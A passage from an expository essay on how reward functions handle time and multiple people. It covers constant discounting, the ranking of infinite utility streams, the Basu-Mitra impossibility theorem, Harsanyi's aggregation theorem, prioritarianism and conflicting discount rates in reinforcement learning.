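If a designer includes the risk of death in both γ and the probabilities, the risk is counted twice. A fixed γ also leaves out the value of reducing the risk. Suppose a community enjoys 10 units a year and has a 1% chance of ending each year. Its expected total is 10/0.01 = 1,000. A safety measure that halves the risk doubles the total to 2,000. But if the designer has fixed γ at 0.99, the calculated total stays at 1,000 and the measure appears worthless. The discount factor must change with the risk to represent the measure's value, as the more general formula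 of Bowling and colleagues allows.

The factor may also change when nobody knows how large the risk is. Suppose the annual risk is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. The chance of surviving the first year is 97%. The chance of surviving a hundred years is about 19%, almost all of it from the case in which the risk is 1%. Anyone alive by then has good evidence that the risk is low, so the factor for the next year is about 0.989. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate makes the effective rate fall over time in this way. Greaves explains that Weitzman's method of averaging discount factors is controversial for investment decisions. The method is correct for survival, because the average of the two survival probabilities is the overall probability.

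### Koopmans's conditions for constant discounting

A rule that discounts different days at different rates can make people abandon their plans. If we divide each value by the delay in days, for instance, A is worth 6/1, or 6, and B is worth 10/10, or 1. If we postpone both options by 30 days, A is worth 6/31, or 0.19, and B is worth 10/40, or 0.25. The person plans to take B, but switches to A once the 30 days have passed. A constant γ can't cause this reversal, because postponing both options multiplies both values by γ³⁰.

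Ramsey used a similar argument about generations. If his generation discounted the first fifty years more steeply than later ones, it would compare the pleasures of 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. He concluded that only a constant rate is consistent with every generation having the same system of preferences.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple conditions on how we rank endless programmes of consumption imply impatience for broad classes of them. His original version had technical faults, including an unintended implication that utility has an upper limit. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, corrected them. Their conditions apply to infinite streams, which list what happens in every period from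 now on:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | We can compare any two streams in the domain, and the comparisons are transitive |
| Sensitivity | What happens in the first period sometimes matters |
| Continuity | The ranking has no sudden jumps among streams that eventually become constant |
| Independence of initial trade-offs | How we trade today against tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes later |
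| Stationarity | If two streams start with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their order |
| Constant equivalent | For every stream, some stream that stays the same forever is exactly as good |
| Tail robustness | If a stream is better than some constant stream, it remains better when we replace its distant future with that constant; likewise for worse |

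A ranking meets all seven conditions if and only if it orders streams by a sum u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, where u is continuous and not constant, the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and every sum is finite. The ranking determines γ uniquely, and u is an interval scale.

Stationarity makes the discount factor constant. If a person would give up 1 unit of utility today for 1.25 tomorrow, but for no less, they must accept the same exchange between any two consecutive days. Each day therefore has 0.8 times the weight of the day before. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the condition on which the theory is most open to empirical challenge, and economists have developed other models of discounting in response to violations of it.

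The requirement that γ is below 1 comes from a different assumption, that every stream of pleasure is exactly as good as some constant stream. Consider a stream with 2 units of pleasure on the first day and 1 unit on every later day. With γ = 0.9, its value is 2 + 9 = 11, the same as that of 1.1 units every day. Without discounting, it is better than 1 unit every day but worse than any larger constant amount, even 1.0001 units every day, because the daily excess eventually adds up to more than 1 unit. No constant stream is therefore exactly as good as this one. An impartial hedonist can accept stationarity and the independence condition but reject the requirement of a constant equivalent.

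### Comparing endless streams without discounting

With γ = 1, the rewards in a finite history add up to a finite total, but those in an endless history may not. For example, one unit a day forever and two units a day forever both have an infinite total, although the second is clearly better.

Stopping the calculation at some distant date doesn't avoid the problem. Nobody knows when the world will end, so a planner still has to decide how much to leave behind at that date, and this depends on the value of what happens afterwards.

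When time is infinite, there can also be no best plan. In an example attributed to David Gale, a community has a cake that never spoils and must decide how much to eat in each period. Each extra slice in a period adds less pleasure than the one before, so sharing more equally between two periods improves any unequal division. The only equal division over infinitely many periods gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan.

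Ramsey's solution for a growing economy was to add up how far each period falls short of the highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and to prefer the plan with the smallest total. Suppose Bliss is 8. A plan that gives 5, 7 and then 8 forever has a total shortfall of 3 + 1 = 4. A plan that gives 6, 6, 7 and then 8 forever has a total shortfall of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the first plan is better. This method works only if the plans approach Bliss quickly enough for the shortfalls to have a finite total.

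Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives three more general ways to compare streams.

- The overtaking comparison ranks one stream above another if, from some day onwards, its running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount.
- The long-run average comparison looks at the lead per day instead, and requires it to stay above some positive amount.
- The patient limit ranks one stream above another if its discounted total is higher for every discount factor close enough to 1.

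The verdicts differ even for simple streams:

| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Long-run average | Patient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | First is better | First is better | First is better |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | First is better | Not ranked | First is better |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | Not ranked | Not ranked | First is better |
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | Not ranked | Not ranked | First is better |

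The long-run average leaves out anything that happens in a finite period. A thousand years of agony followed by 1 unit a day forever has the same average as 1 unit a day from the start. Even an infinite amount of extra pleasure can leave the average unchanged. This happens if one extra unit comes on each of days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because the extra units become increasingly rare.

The overtaking comparison detects both differences, but it sometimes cannot rank two streams. In the last row of the table, for example, the first stream has the higher running total after every odd day and the second after every even day. The comparison also depends on the order of the days. In the version that Bowling and colleagues use, one stream ranks at least as high as another if its running total is never lower from some step onwards. That version ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although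 swapping each pair of neighbouring days turns one into the other. It therefore slightly favours earlier pleasures, even without a discount factor.

The patient limit ranks every pair in the table, but it doesn't give us a discount factor. How close to 1 the factor has to be depends on the streams. With a factor of 0.999999 per day, 1 unit today still ranks above 2 units about 1,900 years from now. Any factor below 1 gives the same ranking if the delay is long enough.

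### The theorem of Basu and Mitra

An impartial utilitarian would like a ranking of endless streams of pleasure to follow two principles. Under the first, strong Pareto, a stream ranks above another if it is at least as good on every day and better on some day. Under the second, swapping the pleasures of two days leaves a stream exactly as good as before.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no assignment of real numbers to infinite streams can satisfy both principles. Their proof is by contradiction and needs only streams of 0s and 1s.

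1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on, and give one to each day. Every fraction gets a day.
2. For any number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream with a pleasure of 1 on every day whose fraction is less than r, and 0 on the other days. S(0.4) begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
3. Let S⁺(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. S⁺(0.4) begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. It is an improvement on S(0.4), so it must have a higher number. The two numbers mark the ends of an interval.
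4. Now compare S⁺(0.4) with S(0.45). Swapping days 1 and 7 in S⁺(0.4) gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, which must have the same number as before. S(0.45) has a pleasure on every day that this new stream does, and on infinitely many others, such as day 14, whose fraction is 3/7. S(0.45) must therefore have a higher number than S⁺(0.4).
5. The interval for 0.4 thus lies entirely below the interval for 0.45. The same argument works for any r and any larger number s, because we can always move the extra pleasure to a day whose fraction is between r and s. No two intervals overlap.
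6. Every interval on the number line contains a rational number, meaning a whole number or a fraction. Since the intervals don't overlap, each value of r would need a rational number of its own. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so the assignment can't exist.

A discounted sum gives every bounded stream a number, but it violates impartiality, because swapping days 1 and 7 changes the total. The long-run average violates the Pareto principle, because S(0.4) and S⁺(0.4) have the same average. Overtaking satisfies both principles, but it compares streams without giving them numbers. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function can reproduce the overtaking ranking.

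This does limited damage to the reward formula. Bowling and colleagues assign numbers only to finite histories, where an undiscounted sum satisfies both principles. They compare policies that run forever by their expected running totals, so they never need a number for an infinite stream. A utilitarian can use the same method with γ = 1, but it can't rank two policies if the one with the higher expected total keeps changing.

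An earlier impossibility result depended on continuity. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, measured the distance between two streams by the largest difference between them on any one day. As Zame summarises the result, a complete and transitive ranking that follows both principles can't be continuous with this measure of distance. The stream 2, 1, 1, 1, … shows how continuity can fail under overtaking. It is worse than any constant stream above 1 unit a day, even 1.0001, but better than a constant stream of exactly 1. A tiny change on each of infinitely many days reverses the order, which a utilitarian can reasonably accept because the changes add up to an infinite total. Basu and Mitra's theorem is harder to avoid because it doesn't assume continuity.

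### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings following both principles exist. He first ranks one stream above another if rearranging finitely many of the first stream's days makes it at least as good as the second on every day and better on some day. A theorem then guarantees that we can extend this partial ranking to every pair of streams. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, under which we can make infinitely many selections at once without any rule for making them, so it gives no method for finding out which of two streams ranks higher.

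Zame proved that the problem extends beyond Svensson's method. Suppose we generate two streams by drawing each day's pleasure at random between 0 and 1. Under any complete ranking that satisfies impartiality and even a weak version of the Pareto principle, the event that the first stream is at least as good as the second has no well-defined probability. If we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker one that permits selections one after another, we can't prove from the usual axioms of set theory that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a definition and prove that it picks out such a ranking.

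Luc Lauwers reached a similar result in a different way. He showed that any such ranking would give us a non-Ramsey set. In this setting, that is a collection of infinite sets of days such that every infinite set of days has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it.

Zame wrongly argued that impartiality leaves almost every pair of streams without a strict winner. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some complete rankings follow both principles and still put one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. They also confirm that Zame's other theorems hold. Their rankings come from an extension like Svensson's, so nobody can use them to find out which of two streams ranks higher.

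Impartiality contradicts the Pareto principle if it applies to rearrangements of infinitely many days, not just to finitely many swaps. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has infinitely many days of each kind, and it still does if we change one 0 to a 1. Some rearrangement of infinitely many days therefore turns the improved stream back into the original, so the two are equally good under impartiality, but the improved stream is better under the Pareto principle. The forum overview *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* therefore distinguishes impartiality about finitely many days from impartiality about infinitely many.

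Another reply is to use hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite quantities that differ by finite amounts. We can give each stream a hyperreal value based on its sequence of running totals, and 2, 1, 1, 1, … then exceeds 1, 1, 1, 1, … by exactly 1. These values satisfy both principles. But we also need a rule for which sets of days are decisive when the lead keeps changing. For the last pair of streams in the table of comparisons, one such rule treats the odd days as decisive and ranks the first stream higher, while another treats the even days as decisive and ranks the second higher. Nothing about the pleasures determines which rule to use, and the complete rule again depends on a form of the axiom of choice. Hyperreal values are also not scalars in the sense of the reward hypothesis.

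Some economists prefer to discount. According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), Arrow accepted, perhaps rather reluctantly, the force of Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ranking of a wide enough range of infinite streams treats everyone equally. Dasgupta answers that even if infinite streams force us to discount, an arbitrarily small rate is enough. Greaves considers this perhaps the most powerful reply in practice. At the rate she gives as an example, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, a pleasure would take about 7 × 10¹⁰¹ years to lose half its weight. Koopmans's argument therefore can't justify rates of 1% or 2%, let alone the 5.5% a day that makes A as good as B.

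Greaves also describes the reply that the human race will eventually die out, so real choices don't involve infinite streams. A constant risk of extinction makes the expected total finite without any time preference, if there is a limit to how much pleasure a year can contain. But the reply requires us to be sure that pleasure will end. If there is even a one in a million chance that a world with 1 unit of pleasure a year lasts forever, its expected total is infinite.

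## Adding up across people

The reward formula has no symbol for the number of people affected, so a designer has to combine everyone's pleasures and pains into one number first. Suppose one outcome gives Peter 10 units of pleasure and Paul none, and another gives them 4 each. The first outcome is better if we add their units (10 versus 8), but the second is better if we look only at whoever has less (0 versus 4).

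Bentham told his readers to add up pleasures and pains across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took this adding up for granted, and that Harsanyi was the first to argue for it convincingly.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The paper begins by noting that economists had abandoned the simple sum of utilities as indefensible, and that Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with a function of whatever form a person's values suggested. Harsanyi showed that two requirements greatly restrict the form this function can take.

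The first is that each person's ranking of lotteries meets the four axioms of expected utility, and so does the ranking of the planner, meaning whoever judges on behalf of the group. The second is Pareto indifference: if everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the planner. As Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem, it follows that for every lottery L

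V(L) = c + w₁V₁(L) + w₂V₂(L) + … + wₙVₙ(L)

Here V is the planner's expected utility, and V₁ to Vₙ are the expected utilities of the n people. The constant c and the weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every lottery.

We can see why with two people. Suppose outcome O gives Peter and Paul each a utility of 0, P gives Peter 1 and Paul 0, and Q gives Peter 0 and Paul 1. We set the planner's utility for O at 0 and let w₁ and w₂ be the planner's utilities for P and Q.

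1. Take any outcome X with a utility of 0.3 for Peter and 0.5 for Paul.
2. Compare it with a lottery that gives P with probability 0.3, Q with probability 0.5 and O otherwise. Peter's expected utility is 0.3 and Paul's is 0.5, so each of them finds the lottery exactly as good as X.
3. By Pareto indifference, the planner does too.
4. The planner values the lottery at its expected utility, 0.3w₁ + 0.5w₂, so X must have the same value.

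Larger utilities must first be scaled down. If Y has a utility of 2 for Peter and 3 for Paul, a 10% chance of Y, and otherwise O, gives them expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.3. That is as good for both as a 20% chance of P, a 30% chance of Q, and otherwise O. A tenth of Y's value is therefore 0.2w₁ + 0.3w₂, so Y's value is 2w₁ + 3w₂. The planner adds across people because expected utility already adds across chances, and unanimity lets us replace any outcome with a lottery.

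This sketch assumes that outcomes like O, P and Q exist. *Measure of Morality* (2025) assumes that every possible list of utilities has a matching outcome, but Pitis's statement of the theorem needs no such assumption. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a planner who violates the Pareto principle (unanimity) only slightly must still use something close to a weighted sum.

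The theorem does not determine the weights. Pareto indifference allows them to be zero or negative. Pitis prefers this weak condition because it lets a planner go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. To make every weight positive, we can require the planner to prefer an option that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. But this requirement does not make the weights equal. We can double all of Peter's utilities and halve his weight without changing any of the planner's choices, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we choose the units of utility. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem. If Sen and Weymark are right, the utilities also need not measure pleasure.

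The set-up also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Peter thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and Paul thinks there is a 10% chance. They consider a bet on rain in which the winner gains 10 units of pleasure and the loser loses 10, and arranging the bet reduces each person's pleasure by 1 unit. Each expects to gain 9 − 1 − 1 = 7 units, so both want to bet. But their combined pleasure falls by 2 units whatever the weather. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's prospects with one set of probabilities, such as the planner's own. Hedonists can easily accept this, because they care about how much pleasure people will probably get, not how much people expect to get.

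### Finding a common unit

In an example from Skyrms and Narens, Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Both options total 7. If we measure Peter's pleasure in a unit a hundred times smaller, his numbers become 500 and 400, so A totals 502 and B totals 403, even though Peter feels exactly what he felt before. Measuring pleasure with time gives each person's scale a meaningful zero, but each person's unit is still arbitrary, so Skyrms and Narens conclude that the sum is meaningless on their account.

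A utilitarian who wants to add up people's utilities therefore needs a common unit from elsewhere. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms that fix the weights. One of them is anonymity, under which swapping two people's preferences changes nothing. In the resulting rule, each person's worst alternative scores 0 and their best scores 1, and the planner adds up the scores.

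Which option has the highest total score can depend on which alternatives set the scale. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by Pearce in which a planner chooses for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, x scores 1 and y scores 0 for each of the four, while the scores are reversed for the fifth, so x has the higher total, 4 to 1. If the scale also covers possibilities in which one of the four dies, the missing toy might lower y's score by only 0.001 for each of them, and y then has the higher total, about 5 to 4.

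Peitler and Schlag prove one theorem for each kind of scale. In the first, the scale depends on the options available at the time, so the value of an outcome can change when an unrelated option appears. A designer who has to write the reward function in advance therefore can't use this scale. In the second, the scale depends on everything that could happen in the setting, which avoids this problem but requires the designer to list all the possibilities.

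Neither version should satisfy a hedonist, who wants equal amounts of pleasure to count equally. If Peter's pleasures range from 0 to 2 units and Paul's from 0 to 20, giving both the same range treats their preferences equally but makes each unit of Peter's pleasure count ten times as much as one of Paul's.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's happiness using Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment. If the smallest improvement each person can notice counts as one unit, we can add the units up across people. But someone who can distinguish 50 levels of pleasure would then count as having five times the capacity for happiness of someone who can distinguish 10, even though their best moments might feel equally good.

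Even with brain readings, a designer would still have to choose how to scale them across people. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* describes hypothetical applications that predict users' dopamine levels, and raises the question of whether they would prioritize people with higher peaks. They would if the designer added up the raw readings, but not if the designer first rescaled everyone's readings to the same range.

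### Multiplying instead of adding

Skyrms and Narens suggest multiplying people's pleasures, because a change of unit then cancels out. In the Peter and Paul example, the products are 5 × 2 = 10 for A and 4 × 3 = 12 for B. With Peter's new unit, they become 1,000 and 1,200, so B still ranks higher.

The product also tends to favour people who are worse off. If one distribution of fruit gives Adam 1 and Eve 20, and another gives them 5 each, the sums are 21 and 10 but the products are 20 and 25. Now suppose they divide $100, with at least $1 each, and Adam's pleasure equals the number of dollars he gets while Eve's equals the square root of hers. The sum is highest when Adam gets $99, but the product is highest when he gets about $67 and Eve gets about $33. If we measure Eve's pleasure in a unit a hundred times smaller, the sum is highest when she gets $99, but the product is still highest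 when she gets about $33.

Multiplying the numbers directly doesn't work for pain, because if everyone is in pain, the result is positive when the number of people is even and negative when it is odd. Skyrms and Narens instead multiply the sizes of the pains and put a minus sign in front. Pains of 1 and 20 then score −20, and two pains of 5 score −25, so the rule ranks concentrating the pain on one person as better. It gives less weight to the worse off, whereas multiplying pleasures gives them more.

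Skyrms and Narens find no sensible rule for cases where some people feel pleasure and others feel pain. They try dividing the group's pleasure by one plus the group's pain. Suppose A gives Eve a pleasure of 2 and Adam a pain of 1, while B gives Eve a pleasure of 1 and leaves Adam at zero. Both options score 1. Multiplying Adam's numbers by 10 lowers A's score to 2/11, so B wins, while dividing them by 10 raises it to about 1.8, so A wins. The ranking again depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Since most choices affect some people well and others badly, the product is of little use as a general replacement for the sum.

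It fails in another way when chance is involved. Suppose Adam's utilities for three prospects A, B and C are 1, 3 and 5, and Eve's are 5, 3 and 1. There is also a lottery that gives A or C with equal probability. The planner can multiply first and then take the expectation, or take each person's expectation first and then multiply:

| Order | A | B | C | Lottery between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
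| Multiply first | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Take expectations first | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

A planner who multiplies first ranks B above the lottery, although Adam and Eve each expect 3 from both and find them equally good. A planner who takes expectations first agrees with Adam and Eve but violates independence, because this planner values A and C at 5 each and an even chance of either at 9. Skyrms and Narens add that most critics of independence would not welcome this violation, because it makes the planner seek risk. By Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants to keep both independence and agreement with unanimous people has to use some version of the sum, which brings back the problem of units.

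### Giving priority to the worse off

Even if we can compare Peter's pleasure with Paul's, someone might think that a unit of pleasure matters more when it goes to a person who has less of it. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. A utilitarian may favour giving money to the poor because an extra pound gives them more pleasure, but a prioritarian gives extra weight to the pleasure itself.

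One way to do this is to add up the square roots of each person's units. This gives (10, 0) a score of 3.16 and (4, 4) a score of 2 + 2 = 4, so the equal outcome ranks higher, whereas under a plain sum the unequal one ranks higher, by 10 to 8. Now consider a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The planner can score each result and average the scores, or score each person's expected units, which are 5 for Peter and 5 for Paul.

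| Option | Sum | Square roots, judging results | Square roots, judging prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) for certain | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip | 10 | 3.16 | 4.47 |

Unlike the sum, the square root gives different answers depending on the order. A planner who judges results chooses (4, 4), although the coin flip has a higher expected pleasure for both Peter and Paul. A planner who judges prospects chooses the coin flip, but regrets it as soon as the coin lands, because the result then scores 3.16 and (4, 4) would have scored 4.

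Pitis explains that if the individual and social numbers are all von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and the planner is indifferent whenever everyone affected is, then any function applied to each person's utility before adding must be a straight line. A rule that uses a curved function to favour the worse off must therefore break one of these conditions. A scalar can represent the rule if it judges results, because it then assigns a number to each history and takes the expected value, but not if it judges prospects, because that violates independence. Someone who wants a scalar reward that favours the worse off therefore has to favour those who turn out worse off, even when everyone affected would rather take the gamble.

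The same choice arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each step has a list of rewards, such as one for each person. Expected scalarised returns combines each history's totals into one number and then averages over histories. Scalarised expected returns averages each total first and then combines the averages. The second order makes sense if the agent acts many times for the same people. Over a year of daily coin flips, Peter and Paul would each win about half the time, but if the agent acts only once, one of them gets nothing.

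Limits on expected totals have the same weakness. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) trains language models by maximising one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds, and defines the constraints in some other problems by a policy's expected cost. Suppose an agent has to maximise Peter's expected pleasure while keeping Paul's expected pleasure at 4 or more. The best policy is to choose (10, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0, 10) with probability 0.4. This gives Peter an expected 6 units and Paul exactly 4, but Paul has a 60% chance of getting nothing. If the threshold applied to every result instead, the agent's best option would be (4, 4).

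### People who discount at different rates

Harsanyi's theorem covers prospects that extend over time, but the reward formula needs a single discount factor. Suppose Peter's yearly discount factor for future pleasure is 0.9 and Paul's is 0.5, and the planner weights them equally in choices about pleasures they share.

| Years from now | Peter | Paul | Average | Average divided by the year before |
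|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

The last column climbs towards 0.9 because Paul's share of the average shrinks every year, so the rate depends increasingly on Peter, who is more patient. With a constant discount factor, the column would stay the same.

The planner will therefore abandon plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. Together they value 10 units today at 20 and 15 units tomorrow at 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If both options come a day later, the values are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so the couple plan to wait for the 15. When the day arrives they change their minds, although neither would do so alone.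 In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a pleasure t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is close to the rule of dividing by the delay, which also made a person switch from option B to option A.

Choosing an average discount factor and applying it consistently doesn't work either. The table below adapts Jackson and Yariv's example. Each plan gives everyone the same pleasure in each of three periods, and the columns show its value at three discount factors.

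| Plan | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

If one person has a factor of 0 and another has a factor of 1, both prefer the second plan to the first. A planner who uses their average, 0.5, prefers the first and so overrules them both. Majority voting can't rank the plans either. If a third person has a factor of 0.5, a majority prefers the second plan to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

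The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), concludes that if people's time preferences differ at all, every method of combining their utilities that respects unanimity must either be inconsistent over time or follow a single person. Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine the preferences of others. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) reports that three-quarters of the participants who acted as planners were more impatient about the present than about the future, and fewer than 2% were consistent. According to the working paper, tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. There were no real delays, so the inconsistency probably came from combining other people's preferences and not from the planners' own impatience.

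Pitis reached a similar result for reinforcement learning. In his example, an agent combines two objectives. Playing earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing once and then working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

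His theorem follows from a few lines of algebra. Each objective's value is its current reward plus its discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂, times its value from the next step on. If the planner's value is the weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ at every step, with one discount factor γ, the terms for future value must match, so w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. If neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ.

Pitis solves this problem by multiplying each weight by its own discount factor after every step. After the agent has played once, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reward now depends on more than the current step, but the agent only has to remember one extra number for each objective.

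*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) derives the same weights in reply to Jackson and Yariv. It points out that the impossibility depends on requiring the planner to rank future plans the same way at every date. In its example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60 and get equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who gives the sisters equal weight again at 70 will want to give Ada some of Bertha's savings, but a planner whose weights have shifted will keep the original division.

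The shifting weights seem fair for a division that the sisters accepted at the start, but they are harder to justify for pleasure itself. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, Paul's weight after ten years is about 0.3% of Peter's, although his pleasures will feel as good then as they do now. Pitis recognises that such a plan gives the first period control over all later ones, and proposes a compromise that gradually reduces the influence of old weights but sacrifices some consistency.

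A hedonist who rejects pure time preference never has to combine different discount factors, because the right factor is 1 for everyone. Differences in mortality don't change this. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will, and treat this as a reason for the couple's discount factors to differ. Suppose Peter has a 10% chance of dying each year and Paul a 50% chance. The expected pleasure from a shared unit is then multiplied by 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81 in successive years, as in the first table of this discussion. But the planner can decide in advance how to respond to the new information that both are alive next year. No reversal follows, provided that the designer makes who is alive part of the state and does not build the risk of death into γ.

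### When the number of people varies

All of these comparisons involve a fixed group, for which the total and the average pleasure always rank options in the same order. They can rank options differently when a choice affects how many people exist. Ten people with 100 units each have a total of 1,000, and 2,000 people with 1 unit each have a total of 2,000, so the second population ranks higher by total. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this kind of conclusion as an objection to utilitarians in 1984, but he also argued against using the average. If Adam and Eve have wonderful lives, ranking by the average implies that it would be worse if a billion billion other people also existed with lives almost as good.

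The position of zero now matters, as it does for histories of different lengths. If we subtract 2 units from each person's total, the ten people together have 980 and the 2,000 people together have −2,000, so the order reverses. The product gives no answer, because the effect of adding a person depends on the unit. Adding someone with a pleasure of 0.5 halves the product, but if we measure pleasure in a unit four times smaller, the 0.5 becomes 2 and adding the same person doubles the product.

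A designer who adds up the pleasures of everyone who exists at each step, and adds nothing for people who don't exist, has adopted the total view. Dividing that sum by the number of people alive at each step gives a version of the average view. Harsanyi's theorem can't be used to choose between them, because it assumes that every option contains the same people.

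## Turning the value of a whole history into a reward for each step

If a ranking of lotteries over histories meets the four axioms of expected utility, every history has a utility. The reward for each step can then be defined as the utility of the history after that step minus the utility of the history before it. If the empty history before the first step has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

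In an earlier example, three hours with intensities 1, 2, 3 were worth 7, and the same hours in reverse order were worth 6. Suppose the utilities build up like this:

| Hours so far | Utility | Reward for the latest hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 |

The reward for an hour at intensity 3 is 3 at the start of a history and 3.5 after hours at intensities 1 and 2, so it depends on more than the hour itself. With ten possible intensities, the last hour of a twenty-hour history could follow any of 10¹⁹ different pasts, and each might require a different reward. Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition under which the reward doesn't have to depend on the past.

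### The fifth axiom

The condition is about differences in value, so we need to express these using only a ranking of lotteries. Suppose A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides gives the expected values of two lotteries, so an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. Lotteries with unequal chances express other ratios between the differences.

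We write t·A for step t followed by A, where A is a history or a lottery over histories. The axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting t in front of any A and B must multiply the difference in value between them by γ(t). To state this in terms of lotteries, let q be 1/(1 + γ(t)). The axiom then requires, where ~ means "exactly as good as", that

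q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A

For example, suppose γ(t) is 0.5, so q is 2/3. Let t be a walk, A a concert and B an evening at home. One lottery gives a 2/3 chance of the walk followed by the concert and a 1/3 chance of just the evening at home. The other gives a 2/3 chance of the walk followed by the evening at home and a 1/3 chance of just the concert. The axiom requires the two lotteries to be equally good.

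According to the theorem, a ranking meets all five axioms if and only if we can rank lotteries by the expected value of a utility u that is 0 for the empty history and satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The reward r(t) depends only on the step.

The main part of the proof is short. In the axiom, let A be the history h and B the empty history. The two lotteries must have the same expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t), which is 1/q, gives

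u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

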